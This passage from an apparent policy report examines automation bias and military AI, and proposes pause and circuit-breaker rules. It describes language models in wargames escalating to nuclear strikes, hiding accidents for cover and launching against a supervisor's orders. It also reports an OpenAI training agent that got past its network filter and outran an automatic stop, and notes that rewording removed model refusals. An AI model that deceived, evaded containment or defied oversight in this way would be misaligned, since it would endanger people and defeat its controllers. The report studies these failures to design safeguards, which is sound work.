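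The update ordered by the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) was due on September 3, but the latest public version is still the one from 2023. The memorandum calls for military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, but it sets no minimum time for that action. It also orders agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on. This removes one more party who might have stopped a system that was going wrong, though a commander would not want a supplier to switch off a defense in the middle of a battle.

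Anthropic had already fought the Pentagon over a related question. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon decided in January to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company.

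Some members of Congress want tighter rules. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how a rewrite in 90 days would prevent friendly fire. He raised the possibility that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident so that an ally would close its bases to American forces. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee would extend the directive to mission planning. The directive would then cover software that only recommends targets, which it now mostly leaves out.

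### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On March 23, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew near the border saw a symbol for an incoming radar-homing missile. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. The British board of inquiry thought the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning the aircrew.

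The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defense. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had to reach headquarters by radio through a neighboring battery and lacked the wider picture of who was flying nearby. The board found that the criteria for classifying an object as a missile were too broad, and that the crew had trained to recognize general threats but had not practiced identifying false alarms. It concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

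Days later, the pilot of an American F-16 got a cockpit warning that a radar had locked on to his plane. He fired a missile at the radar, which turned out to belong to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt.

On April 2 a Patriot battery killed the pilot of a US Navy Hornet. According to Scharre, commanders had told crews to keep their launchers on standby to prevent a repeat of the Tornado shooting. When screens showed what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The system was still on automatic, so it fired as soon as they were ready. The officer meant the order only as preparation, but it was the last point at which a person could have stopped the launch. Similarly, the Kaiser's order to mobilize in 1914 had the hidden consequence of setting off the attack on Liège.

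The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined the shootings and published its summary in 2005. It criticized the identification equipment and the weak links between batteries and the rest of the air defense network. It also found that the Army ran Patriot largely automatically and trained operators to trust the software. That approach would suit heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

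Because friendly sorties far outnumbered missiles, even a very accurate system could be dangerous. If the software mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms in the campaign alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. An operator who had trained only on real attacks would have no reason to expect so many false alarms.

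John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the shootings for the Army, argued that the role itself was badly designed. People are poor at watching a reliable machine for hours and then judging it in seconds. He wanted operators to have much deeper training, but that is expensive, and armies often adopt automation partly to save on training and staff.

### When people in the loop got it wrong

The crew of the cruiser *Vincennes* had full control of their weapons on July 3, 1988, but still shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The *Vincennes* brought it down with two missiles about seven minutes later.

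Sailors in the control room had reported the airliner as an F-14 fighter, and some called out that it was descending towards the ship. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared those reports with tapes from the ship's Aegis system, which showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian code. One operator had left his equipment pointed at the airport at Bandar Abbas, so he had probably picked up the military code of another plane on the ground there.

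The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of a possible threat. The crew radioed repeated warnings and got no reply. Fogarty's report concluded that the crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected, an error it called "scenario fulfillment". Aegis's large screens did not show altitude, so an operator had to compare readings on a small one to tell whether a plane was climbing.

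In this case, more trust in the machine would have saved the airliner. But the crew were also afraid of repeating what had happened to the *Stark* a year earlier, when sailors waited and died. The captain of the *Sides*, a nearby frigate, saw the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat. He was not under attack from gunboats, and he noticed that the aircraft was not using the radar a fighter would need.

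Many Iranian officials never believed that the shooting down of Flight 655 was a mistake. Iran did not retaliate with a wider war, and it accepted a ceasefire with Iraq about two weeks later. Some historians think it did so partly because its leaders believed the United States was about to join the fighting against them. Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* includes advice from the law professor Ashley Deeks that adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's, so states should hesitate to use machines that are no more accurate than people. Leys had hoped that blaming a machine would make forgiveness easier. Flight 655 suggests that adversaries may not forgive either kind of error.

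Newer equipment has not solved the problem. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a Navy Hornet that was returning to its aircraft carrier over the Red Sea, and fired at another. Both airmen in the downed plane ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation, released a year later, found that the crew had mistaken the planes for cruise missiles after a long night of real attacks. Systems that should have marked the planes as friendly had not worked properly, and the crew had trained too little with the rest of the carrier group. People in the control room failed to correct the captain's misreading of the situation, just as nobody had corrected Rogers's.

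### The strike at Minab

In the war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, American forces used software to find and rank targets on a much larger scale. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, had helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children.

The deaths and the use of Maven in the campaign are well established, but the software's contribution to this strike is not. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the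 final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

If an old file listed the building as a military site, a person working from paper could have made the same mistake, as American planners did in 1999 when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The main question about AI would then be whether it left people less opportunity to catch the error. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but twenty teams sharing the work equally would each have had nearly half an hour per target, and planners had probably examined many of the targets before the war. The rate alone therefore does not show that anyone approved the school as a target without properly reviewing it. Only records of who reviewed it, for how long and against what other information could show that.

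Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports on a September hearing in Congress and quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Mysyshyn told members that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge a recommendation.

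### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without questioning it. Psychologists first studied it in cockpits. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students fly a simple simulated mission. All had gauges that were always right, and half also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students using it noticed the problem 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

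Expertise offered little protection. A year earlier, Mosier and colleagues had put 25 airline pilots in a simulator and sent them a false engine-fire message. Every pilot who received it shut the engine down, although the other instruments looked normal. About two-thirds later remembered at least one confirming sign that had never appeared. The *Vincennes* crew's reports of a descending plane look like the same kind of error.

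A 2024 study by Colin Holbrook and colleagues came closer to military decisions. It showed more than 550 people a quick series of images, then asked them to recall whether one image had been marked as an enemy or a civilian and to decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their choice in 58 percent of cases in one experiment and 67 percent in the other, and their accuracy fell sharply. The images went by so fast that people had good reason to doubt themselves, so these figures probably overstate how readily a trained operator would give way on a clear picture. They may be more accurate for someone who has only seconds to look at a blurred one.

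More time seems to help people catch an AI's errors. In a small 2022 study, Charvi Rastogi and colleagues gave people between 10 and 25 seconds to judge a case after seeing an AI's prediction, and sometimes made the prediction wrong. People with more time rejected the wrong predictions more often. But the task was about students' grades, and waiting put no one in danger.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest test of automation bias in a security setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then saw advice that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI, described as more or less competent, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance leveled off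 among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and general trust in AI also affected how people used the advice.

If this pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make supervisors worse by moving them from mild suspicion to overconfidence. But the participants were members of the public who had never served in an air defense unit. An operator's experience with a particular system may matter more than general knowledge of AI.

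### People who distrust the machine

Other research finds that people abandon machines too quickly. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use its forecasts, even when they had also seen it do better than a person. They forgave a human forecaster's mistakes more easily.

Frequent false alarms have a similar effect outside the laboratory. In 1997 a Korean airliner hit a hill while approaching Guam, and 228 people died. The airport had a system to warn controllers about planes flying too low, but officials had largely disabled it to stop the false alarms. Nuclear warning crew members have also doubted their equipment, most famously Stanislav Petrov in 1983.

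These findings fit together reasonably well if people base their trust mainly on what they have recently seen a system do. Supervisors learn to stop checking a system that is nearly always right and to ignore one that often errs. Neither kind of experience teaches them to recognize which alarm is wrong. The Patriot crews also saw few false alarms in exercises, so their training made the system look more reliable than it was in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

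### Telling whether a supervisor can refuse

The Department of Defense's definition of a supervised weapon comes close to setting a time limit for intervention, since it requires that an operator be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A person watching a Phalanx can stop it after the first burst, and a few stray rounds may be acceptable damage, but a Patriot's first missile can kill a pilot. The time available to intervene should be measured from when the operator could first notice something wrong to the last moment when stopping still helped. In the Tornado case that interval was a minute at most, and in the Hornet case it ended before anyone at the battery knew something was wrong.

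Extra time helps a supervisor little if the only thing to check is the machine's own report. On the *Sides*, a separate crew was watching the same plane. The crew that shot down the Tornado had one radar, one unanswered query and a radio relay. A working link to an air controller who knew the Tornado's route could have helped them, but a second screen showing the same software's output would not have.

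Practice in refusing recommendations is easy to neglect because nobody notices its absence in a year without accidents. Suppose a targeting system is wrong 2 percent of the time, and an officer approves 500 recommendations in a row. The chance that all 500 were correct is about one in 24,000, so the officer has almost certainly approved some errors. If the true error rate is unknown, though, the same record could come from an excellent system or from an officer who isn't checking. Commanders can find out only by putting false targets into exercises and counting how many the operators reject.

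The directive requires training and clear procedures for switching a system off, but not that count. In 2024 Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita of Georgetown University compared the two services' air defenses and found that the Army had tended to rely on Patriot's automation, while the Navy trained Aegis crews to treat the system as an extension of their own decisions. The Navy's approach looks better suited to refusal, but *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* were both Aegis ships whose crews were making the decisions themselves.

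When the interval is only a few seconds, as with Phalanx, even well-trained supervisors cannot make a considered decision to refuse. Their real decision is whether to switch the weapon to automatic, which depends on knowing who is nearby and how long the threat will last. The *Jarrett*'s crew switched theirs to automatic with a friendly battleship within the weapon's range.

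## What do simulated crises with AI agents show?

Phalanx and Patriot have combat records, but no AI agent is publicly known to have handled a real crisis. So researchers have put language models in charge of invented countries and recorded their choices.

### From human players to language models

In 2020, RAND published the results of a wargame in which people played countries with autonomous weapons. In the scenario, China dominated its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance it. The speed of the weapons led to inadvertent escalation. Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team had wondered whether robots might destroy only each other without anyone caring. But the fighting killed people, and the first deaths changed how everyone played. Players also changed how much autonomy their forces had in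 order to show resolve. Because the weapons were imaginary, the game is better evidence of how people react to autonomous forces than of how the software would behave.

Language models made it possible to simulate crises without human players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight agents, all using the same model, run eight invented countries. Each agent received a description of every country. Some countries were content with the existing order, and others wanted to change it. The researchers told the agents that AI also ran the other countries and that their actions would have real consequences.

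A game lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn, each agent wrote a short private assessment and chose up to three actions from a menu of 27, which ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. Agents could also send public or private messages. The program revealed all the moves at once, and a separate language model described their consequences. Agents could see one another's past actions but not their private assessments. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

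All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested escalated, even when the game began without a conflict. They built up their arsenals in response to one another, escalated in sudden jumps that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human feedback, escalated the most. Nobody outside the game could stop a move, so every choice took effect.

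### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used newer models and a harsher setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. There were 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had committed.

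In 95 percent of the games, at least one side chose a limited nuclear strike or a higher option on the menu. Two of the higher options are only threats, so that figure may include games in which nobody fired. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases began with a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2.

The program had turned those two choices into full nuclear war. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even just a signal, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of substituting a more severe one. Only the side responsible knew that this was an accident. It could say so publicly, but its opponent had no way to check. Moscow faced a similar problem after the U-2 shoot-down of October 1962. In the simulations, models sometimes saw an advantage in staying silent about an accident. In one game, Claude reasoned that its accident could cover for a deliberate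 nuclear move.

The models made no concessions in about 650 decisions, though eight of the 30 options were concessions, the mildest of them a symbolic gesture of restraint. The most conciliatory option they chose, 45 times, was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions. They did sometimes reduce the violence. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated on the next turn about a quarter of the time.

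The game's rules partly explain this. Territory shifted toward whichever side had chosen the more severe action, and a large enough lead won the game outright. A full nuclear attack counted as mutual destruction only if both sides launched one on the same turn. Khrushchev's withdrawal from Cuba, in return for American promises, would have counted as lost ground. Even so, a symbolic gesture would have lost a side hardly more ground than returning to the starting positions, so the rules do not fully explain why no model ever tried one.

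### The effect of a deadline

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve each ended at a fixed turn between the 12th and the 20th, and whoever held more territory at that point won. The table's win counts leave out games that models played against themselves. Severity runs from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for full nuclear war, with a limited nuclear strike at 450. The models never saw these numbers.

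| Model | Games won, no deadline | Games won, deadline | Average severity, no deadline | Average severity, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 was restrained when it could expect another turn, and it lost steadily because of this. With a deadline, it chose a limited nuclear strike or a more severe action in every game. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", used a nuclear weapon and won. The other two models were about as aggressive with a deadline as without one, so the large effect comes from one model in a few games.

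The deadline games also used different stories. In one scenario, both leaders were told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. In another, they were told that all options must be considered because the regime's survival was at stake. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Two details suggest that the deadline still mattered. The mineral scenario mentions neither nuclear weapons nor national survival, but GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons there anyway. Payne also reports that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the first-strike scenario in which the program did not enforce the deadline, but gives no figures for those rounds.

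The deadline removed the models' chance to recover later, but it did not shorten their deliberation, because they went through the same steps on the last turn as on the first. GPT-5.2 was therefore in a position more like Joffre's in 1914, or a trader's just before a market halt, than like Petrov's. If real agents behave this way, a few extra minutes to think would do little to restrain them. Making it safer to wait would help more, for example with forces that can survive a first strike.

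### Small chances in a long crisis

A much larger study seems to contradict Payne. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models what a government should do in 76 nuclear crises written by experts. They varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. Both studies tested GPT-5.2.

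Much of the gap arises because Jensen and colleagues report a share of single answers, while Payne reports a share of whole games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 choices by the two sides together. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half the games would include at least one strike.

Payne's figures also allow a rough comparison by choice. In 28 cases, or about 4 percent of all choices, a model chose a limited strike or something more severe and the game continued for another turn. Including strikes on the last turn of a game could raise that share to 11 percent at most. Payne's models therefore chose to use nuclear weapons several times as often as those in the benchmark, but this difference is far smaller than the one between 95 percent and 2 percent. Deadlines, an opponent's earlier provocations and rules that reward force could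 account for the remaining difference.

Anyone who approves an agent in advance should give more weight to how it behaves over a whole crisis than to how it makes a single decision. An agent that holds back 98 times in 100 would look safe in a test of single decisions, but in an exchange of automated replies it might make a hundred decisions before anyone could intervene.

The benchmark also shows how hard it is to know what one is approving. All five answers to the same question agreed in only 43 percent of escalation prompts. In 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear option in another. Models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of that difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines.

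### Standing orders near Taiwan

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test of standing orders, and it also compared models with experts. It put 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds into 48 teams, and used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to simulate teams in the same situation. In the scenario, an American carrier group faced a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and each team recommended rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of the team's advice. It malfunctioned and caused Chinese casualties, and the team had to plan what to do next.

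All three models chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts did. This option rules out a first strike, but it also pre-authorizes return fire if the other side shoots first. Another available option, to hold fire until the president approved, would have kept a pause point.

The study's results are more mixed than Payne's summary that models were significantly more aggressive than experts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became more aggressive when they simulated a team discussion before deciding, and this made them more like the human teams. The experts were not especially careful about the weapon either, since telling them that it was inaccurate or that its crew had little training made no significant difference to what they recommended.

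The simulated discussions were a poor substitute for real ones because the advisers hardly ever disagreed. Describing them all as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change their decisions. Kennedy could draw on disagreement among his advisers in 1962, but a president who consulted several copies of one model might hear the same opinion several times.

The game had only two moves, and the orders a team wrote in the first did not affect the second. It therefore shows which standing orders people and models choose, but not what happens when those orders are carried out.

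### Making agents less aggressive

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested whether users without technical skill could reduce escalation. They reran Rivera and colleagues' game from its peaceful starting point, using Mistral-7B, a small open model they expected to be hard to restrain. They tried lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, and adding fewer than 50 words to its instructions. They ran ten games with each change.

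| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The last instruction also eliminated nuclear attacks, which had occurred roughly six times in the ten original games. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

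Their results show that how much a model escalates can be changed. But the scores still rose over the 14 days, though more slowly, and the experiments did not include other models or a game that began with an attack. A low temperature makes a model more predictable, but not necessarily less likely to escalate. In the benchmark, Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often. A government that fears looking weak can also easily delete the 50-word instruction in the middle of a crisis.

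More reasoning does not reliably help either. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision, whether to launch against a country that could not retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs. That rose to 93 percent when it was told to write out all its analysis in English, but was 37 percent when it was told to write the analysis in Japanese. Lamparth and colleagues also found that models became less likely to hold fire, or to leave the AI weapon unused, as the simulated discussion grew longer.

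The content of a model's reasoning therefore seems to matter more than its length. Another thousand words about the same facts adds no new information, so it is not the kind of pause that Kennedy had in 1962.

### How far the results carry over

Simulated crises have no real victims, and their wording can avoid any suggestion of them. Touchent's instructions described the decision as an academic game, stated that the leadership expected to win, and did not mention civilians. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, had refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Launch rates from such a game are weak evidence of how often a model would launch if it believed the weapons were real, but better evidence that a change of wording can remove a refusal.

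Real history is an imperfect substitute. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) mentions WarAgent, a project that replays the First World War with language models. But these models are trained on many accounts of how that war began, so their choices can't show how they would act without hindsight. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, compares the models' moves with those of governments in territorial disputes involving superpowers from 1945 to 2015. This at least provides a human standard from crises with real stakes. The studies by Payne and by Jensen and colleagues have no such standard.

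Developers have since released stronger successors to the models in these studies, so the exact percentages will soon be outdated. But the sensitivity to wording and setting has appeared in several generations of models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2.

The results also have different implications for AI advisers and for agents with authority to act. Rivera and colleagues consider an adviser safer because a person makes the decision, though automation bias can weaken that safeguard. An adviser's inconsistency is easy to discover because a staff officer can ask the same question five times, see that one answer is a nuclear threat, and ask why. An agent with authority acts on the first answer it produces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and in which better reasoning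 did not prevent this.

None of the games with language models had a person review the agent's choices before they took effect, so the games cannot show how many bad choices a supervisor would have caught. On delegation, they support the limited conclusion that a government cannot use an agent's restraint in one setting to predict how it will act in another.

### An experiment on the pause itself

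No published study appears to have isolated the effect of removing a pause. Payne varied the deadline but not the time to reconsider a move. Rivera and colleagues let agents exchange private messages but did not compare those games with games without messages. Jensen and colleagues offered no option to ask for more information or to signal privately, and they list longer exchanges and tests with people as future work.

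An experiment could start with one standing order, such as to strike the source of any jamming that blinds a ship's radar. The program would trigger the order in every game. In half the games the jamming would be an attack, and in the other half a fault. Researchers would then assign each game at random to one of four conditions:

- The strike happens at once.
- The decision-maker must reconsider after ten minutes but learns nothing new.
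- The decision-maker must reconsider after ten minutes, and evidence about the cause of the jamming arrives in the meantime.
- The same evidence arrives, and the decision-maker can also talk privately to the other side.

The story, the forces and any final deadline would stay the same in every game. A language model would make the decision in some games and a team of people in others. The study would mainly measure how often a fault led to a strike and how much damage a real attack did while the defender waited. Both measures are necessary, because a defender who avoids every mistaken strike by pausing might also lose the ship in a real attack. Payne's scoring automatically rewards the more violent side, and the scoring here would have to avoid that.

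Ten minutes of game time have no effect on a model unless something happens during them, so the second condition would mostly test whether asking the model again changes its answer. With human players, the ten minutes would have to pass in real time.

If half of all faults led to a strike without a pause, researchers would need about 390 fault games in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop to 40 percent. Running that many games is easy with models but hard with experts. With 48 teams split between two conditions, as in Lamparth and colleagues' study, researchers could reliably detect only a very large drop, such as from 50 percent to about 12. Each team could play several crises, but a team that had already struck because of a fault would probably be more suspicious the next time.

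## What design rules keep a pause in a state's own systems?

Nobody has measured how much a pause helps in a crisis, but governments are already buying automated systems and have to write rules for them. Nine rules could help a state keep pause points in its own systems, and none requires an enemy's consent. No one has tested them on two automated forces fighting each other. The evidence for them comes from other fields and older weapons, and is stronger for some than for others.

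| Rule | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Let machines take only defensive or reversible actions | Common in ship and network defense, but no comparison of forces with and without it |
| Keep the reply ratio below 1 and cap the total damage | Arithmetic and analogy only |
| Hold before any irreversible step | Checks lasting minutes exposed real nuclear false alarms, but no test of a fixed hold |
| Halt after a set number or intensity of exchanges | Tested in markets and nuclear reactors, analogy for war |
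| Hold fire when communication fails | Used for nuclear bombers and civilian drones |
| Let authority expire unless someone renews it | Used for naval mines and computer access |
| Write plans in separable parts, each with a way back | Historical comparison only |
| Require confirmation from an independent kind of sensor | Worked in real nuclear false alarms |
| Keep a stop channel outside the agent's reach | In use at an AI company, where an earlier automatic stop had failed |

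### What a machine may do by itself

One design rule is to let machines act alone only when the action is defensive or can be undone. Blocking suspicious network traffic is both. Shooting down a missile can't be undone, but it is defensive and normally destroys only the missile. A counter-attack on the computer or launcher that seems responsible is neither, so a person has to approve it. If MonsterMind worked as Edward Snowden described, this rule would have let it block attacks automatically but not strike back without a person's approval.

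Some useful responses to a warning hurt nobody, even if the warning is false. A ship that turns to evade a missile, for example, loses only a few minutes if there was no missile. In the policy advice that Erskine collected, Benjamin Zala, who studies nuclear politics, wants to limit what governments do with AI-assisted warning data, but calculating how to evade an attack is one of the uses he favors.

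The word "defensive" needs a narrow definition. Patriot batteries were defending troops in 2003 when they killed three airmen. A workable rule would list the objects a weapon may destroy and turn automatic fire off when friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby. This would slow retaliation, since an enemy launcher can keep firing until a person approves a strike on it. An enemy can also provoke defensive reactions on purpose. If a port automatically disconnects its computers when it detects suspicious traffic, an enemy can close the port by sending a few thousand suspicious messages.

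If an automated system is allowed to retaliate, its reply ratio (the strength of its response relative to the attack) should be well below 1, to leave a margin for an opponent that hits back harder than it was hit. At a ratio of 0.5, the exchange shrinks as long as the opponent's responses are less than twice as strong as the attacks they answer.

The system also needs a cap on the total damage it may do before a person decides again, because even an exchange that shrinks each round can do a lot of harm. If one state answers each blow with half its force and its opponent answers with 1.9 times the force, the first state's replies add up to ten times the first blow before the exchange dies out. The cap must be able to stop the weapon, whereas Knight Capital's limit could not stop its trading software.

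A state can learn more about its own reply ratio by testing its systems, even though it cannot learn its enemy's. In Erskine's collection, Ashley Deeks suggests that the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) test their military AI systems against each other, in adversarial as well as cooperative roles. An ally's system is only a stand-in for an enemy's, but such tests could reveal that a reply designed to be small had grown in practice.

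A low ratio means an attacker does more damage than it suffers in every automated exchange, at least until a person steps in. The attacker could also use up the cap with cheap decoys, then launch its real attack once the system can no longer retaliate automatically.

### Time to assess, and a limit on rounds

A minimum hold makes a system wait before any irreversible step, however certain its evidence looks. Its length should be based on measurements of how long people take to assess a warning and stop the system. This has sometimes taken far longer than the few minutes NORAD needed in 1979.

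On September 20, 2026, an AI agent in training at OpenAI used a gap in its network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

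Staff acknowledged the alert in three minutes, but the agent took fifty times as long to stop. A hold has to cover the full time until the agent stops, so that is the time a company should measure. The measurements should come from unannounced drills and include the slow ones, because a hold equal to the median time would be too short for half of all assessments.

The default at the end of the hold matters as much as its length. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month before the incident, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. The equivalent for a weapon would be not to fire if the warning is still unresolved when the hold ends. If the September alert was of this class, OpenAI's staff missed the limit by two hours, so a written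 deadline evidently needs a mechanism to enforce it.

Holds also tend to shrink. Toni Erskine and Jenny Davis warn in Erskine's collection that a state may cut the time it allots to checking AI predictions until checking looks redundant or becomes impossible. Neil Renic, another contributor, argues that organizations that remove all the slack from decisions on force become brittle when conditions change. He proposes virtual-reality exercises that shorten the time for a decision until people can no longer reason about it or override the machine. Designers could then measure the minimum time people need.

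A circuit breaker counts exchanges, or adds up their severity, and halts the automatic replies when the total reaches a set limit. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends circuit breakers, which are quick to reset, for accidents. It recommends different measures against a deliberate adversary, ones that responders keep in force until they are confident they have contained the threat. But a commander may not know in the first minutes of a clash whether an accident or an enemy caused it.

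The breaker therefore has to be tolerable in both cases. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes that it pause offensive action but keep surveillance and reconnaissance running. Close-in defense should probably stay on too, because a ship that stops shooting back still has to protect itself. Nuclear reactors have a similar device, called SCRAM, which shuts down the chain reaction when a measurement passes a safety limit. At Fukushima in 2011, it worked as designed after the earthquake, but the fuel still needed cooling, and three reactors melted down after the tsunami knocked out the power.

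A breaker can also work in steps, as *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes for AI agents that trade with each other. If transactions suddenly speed up, the system first limits how often the fastest agents may act, and it pauses all nonessential activity only in a serious case. Normal operation resumes once someone has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. A military version might double the delay before each reply after three exchanges and stop automatic replies after ten.

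A state can halt only its own systems, so an enemy who knows what triggers the halt can trigger it on purpose and attack while it lasts. This is a good reason to halt only automatic counter-attacks, so that commanders can still order a counter-attack themselves.

### Lost contact and old orders

A system that loses contact with its commanders should hold fire. From the late 1950s, American bombers that took off on a warning flew only to a set point and turned back unless they received a coded order to continue. Many civilian drones fly home or land when they lose their radio link. By contrast, the Soviet Perimeter system could pass launch authority to a bunker crew when it lost contact with the General Staff.

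This rule has an obvious drawback in Ukraine, where a jammer could disarm an army whose drones aborted their missions whenever they lost contact. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's autonomy directive had a sensible compromise for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles. If they lost contact, they could still attack targets that an operator had already selected, but they could not select new ones. That limits the damage from a lost link, but it does not help if the operator chose the wrong target or a ceasefire has begun since.

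Making authority expire deals with orders that stay in force after the reasons for them have gone, like those of the submersible in Leys's scenario, and with forgotten functions like Knight Capital's Power Peg. Navies accepted a version of this rule in a 1907 convention, which forbids drifting mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control.

How long authority should last depends on how often the owner can reach the system. Authority for a network defense might need daily renewal, but a submersible that surfaces once a week could not meet that schedule. Renewal can also become a formality, with an officer signing the same page every morning. To prevent this, the form could require the officer to state what has changed since the last signature and whether the trigger still means the same thing.

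A fixed expiry time also gives commanders a reason to act early, much as an approaching market halt gives traders a reason to sell. An officer whose authority to strike ends at six in the morning may prefer to use it at five. The danger is smaller if renewal is easy and the officer expects to get it.

### Plans that come apart, sensors that fail separately

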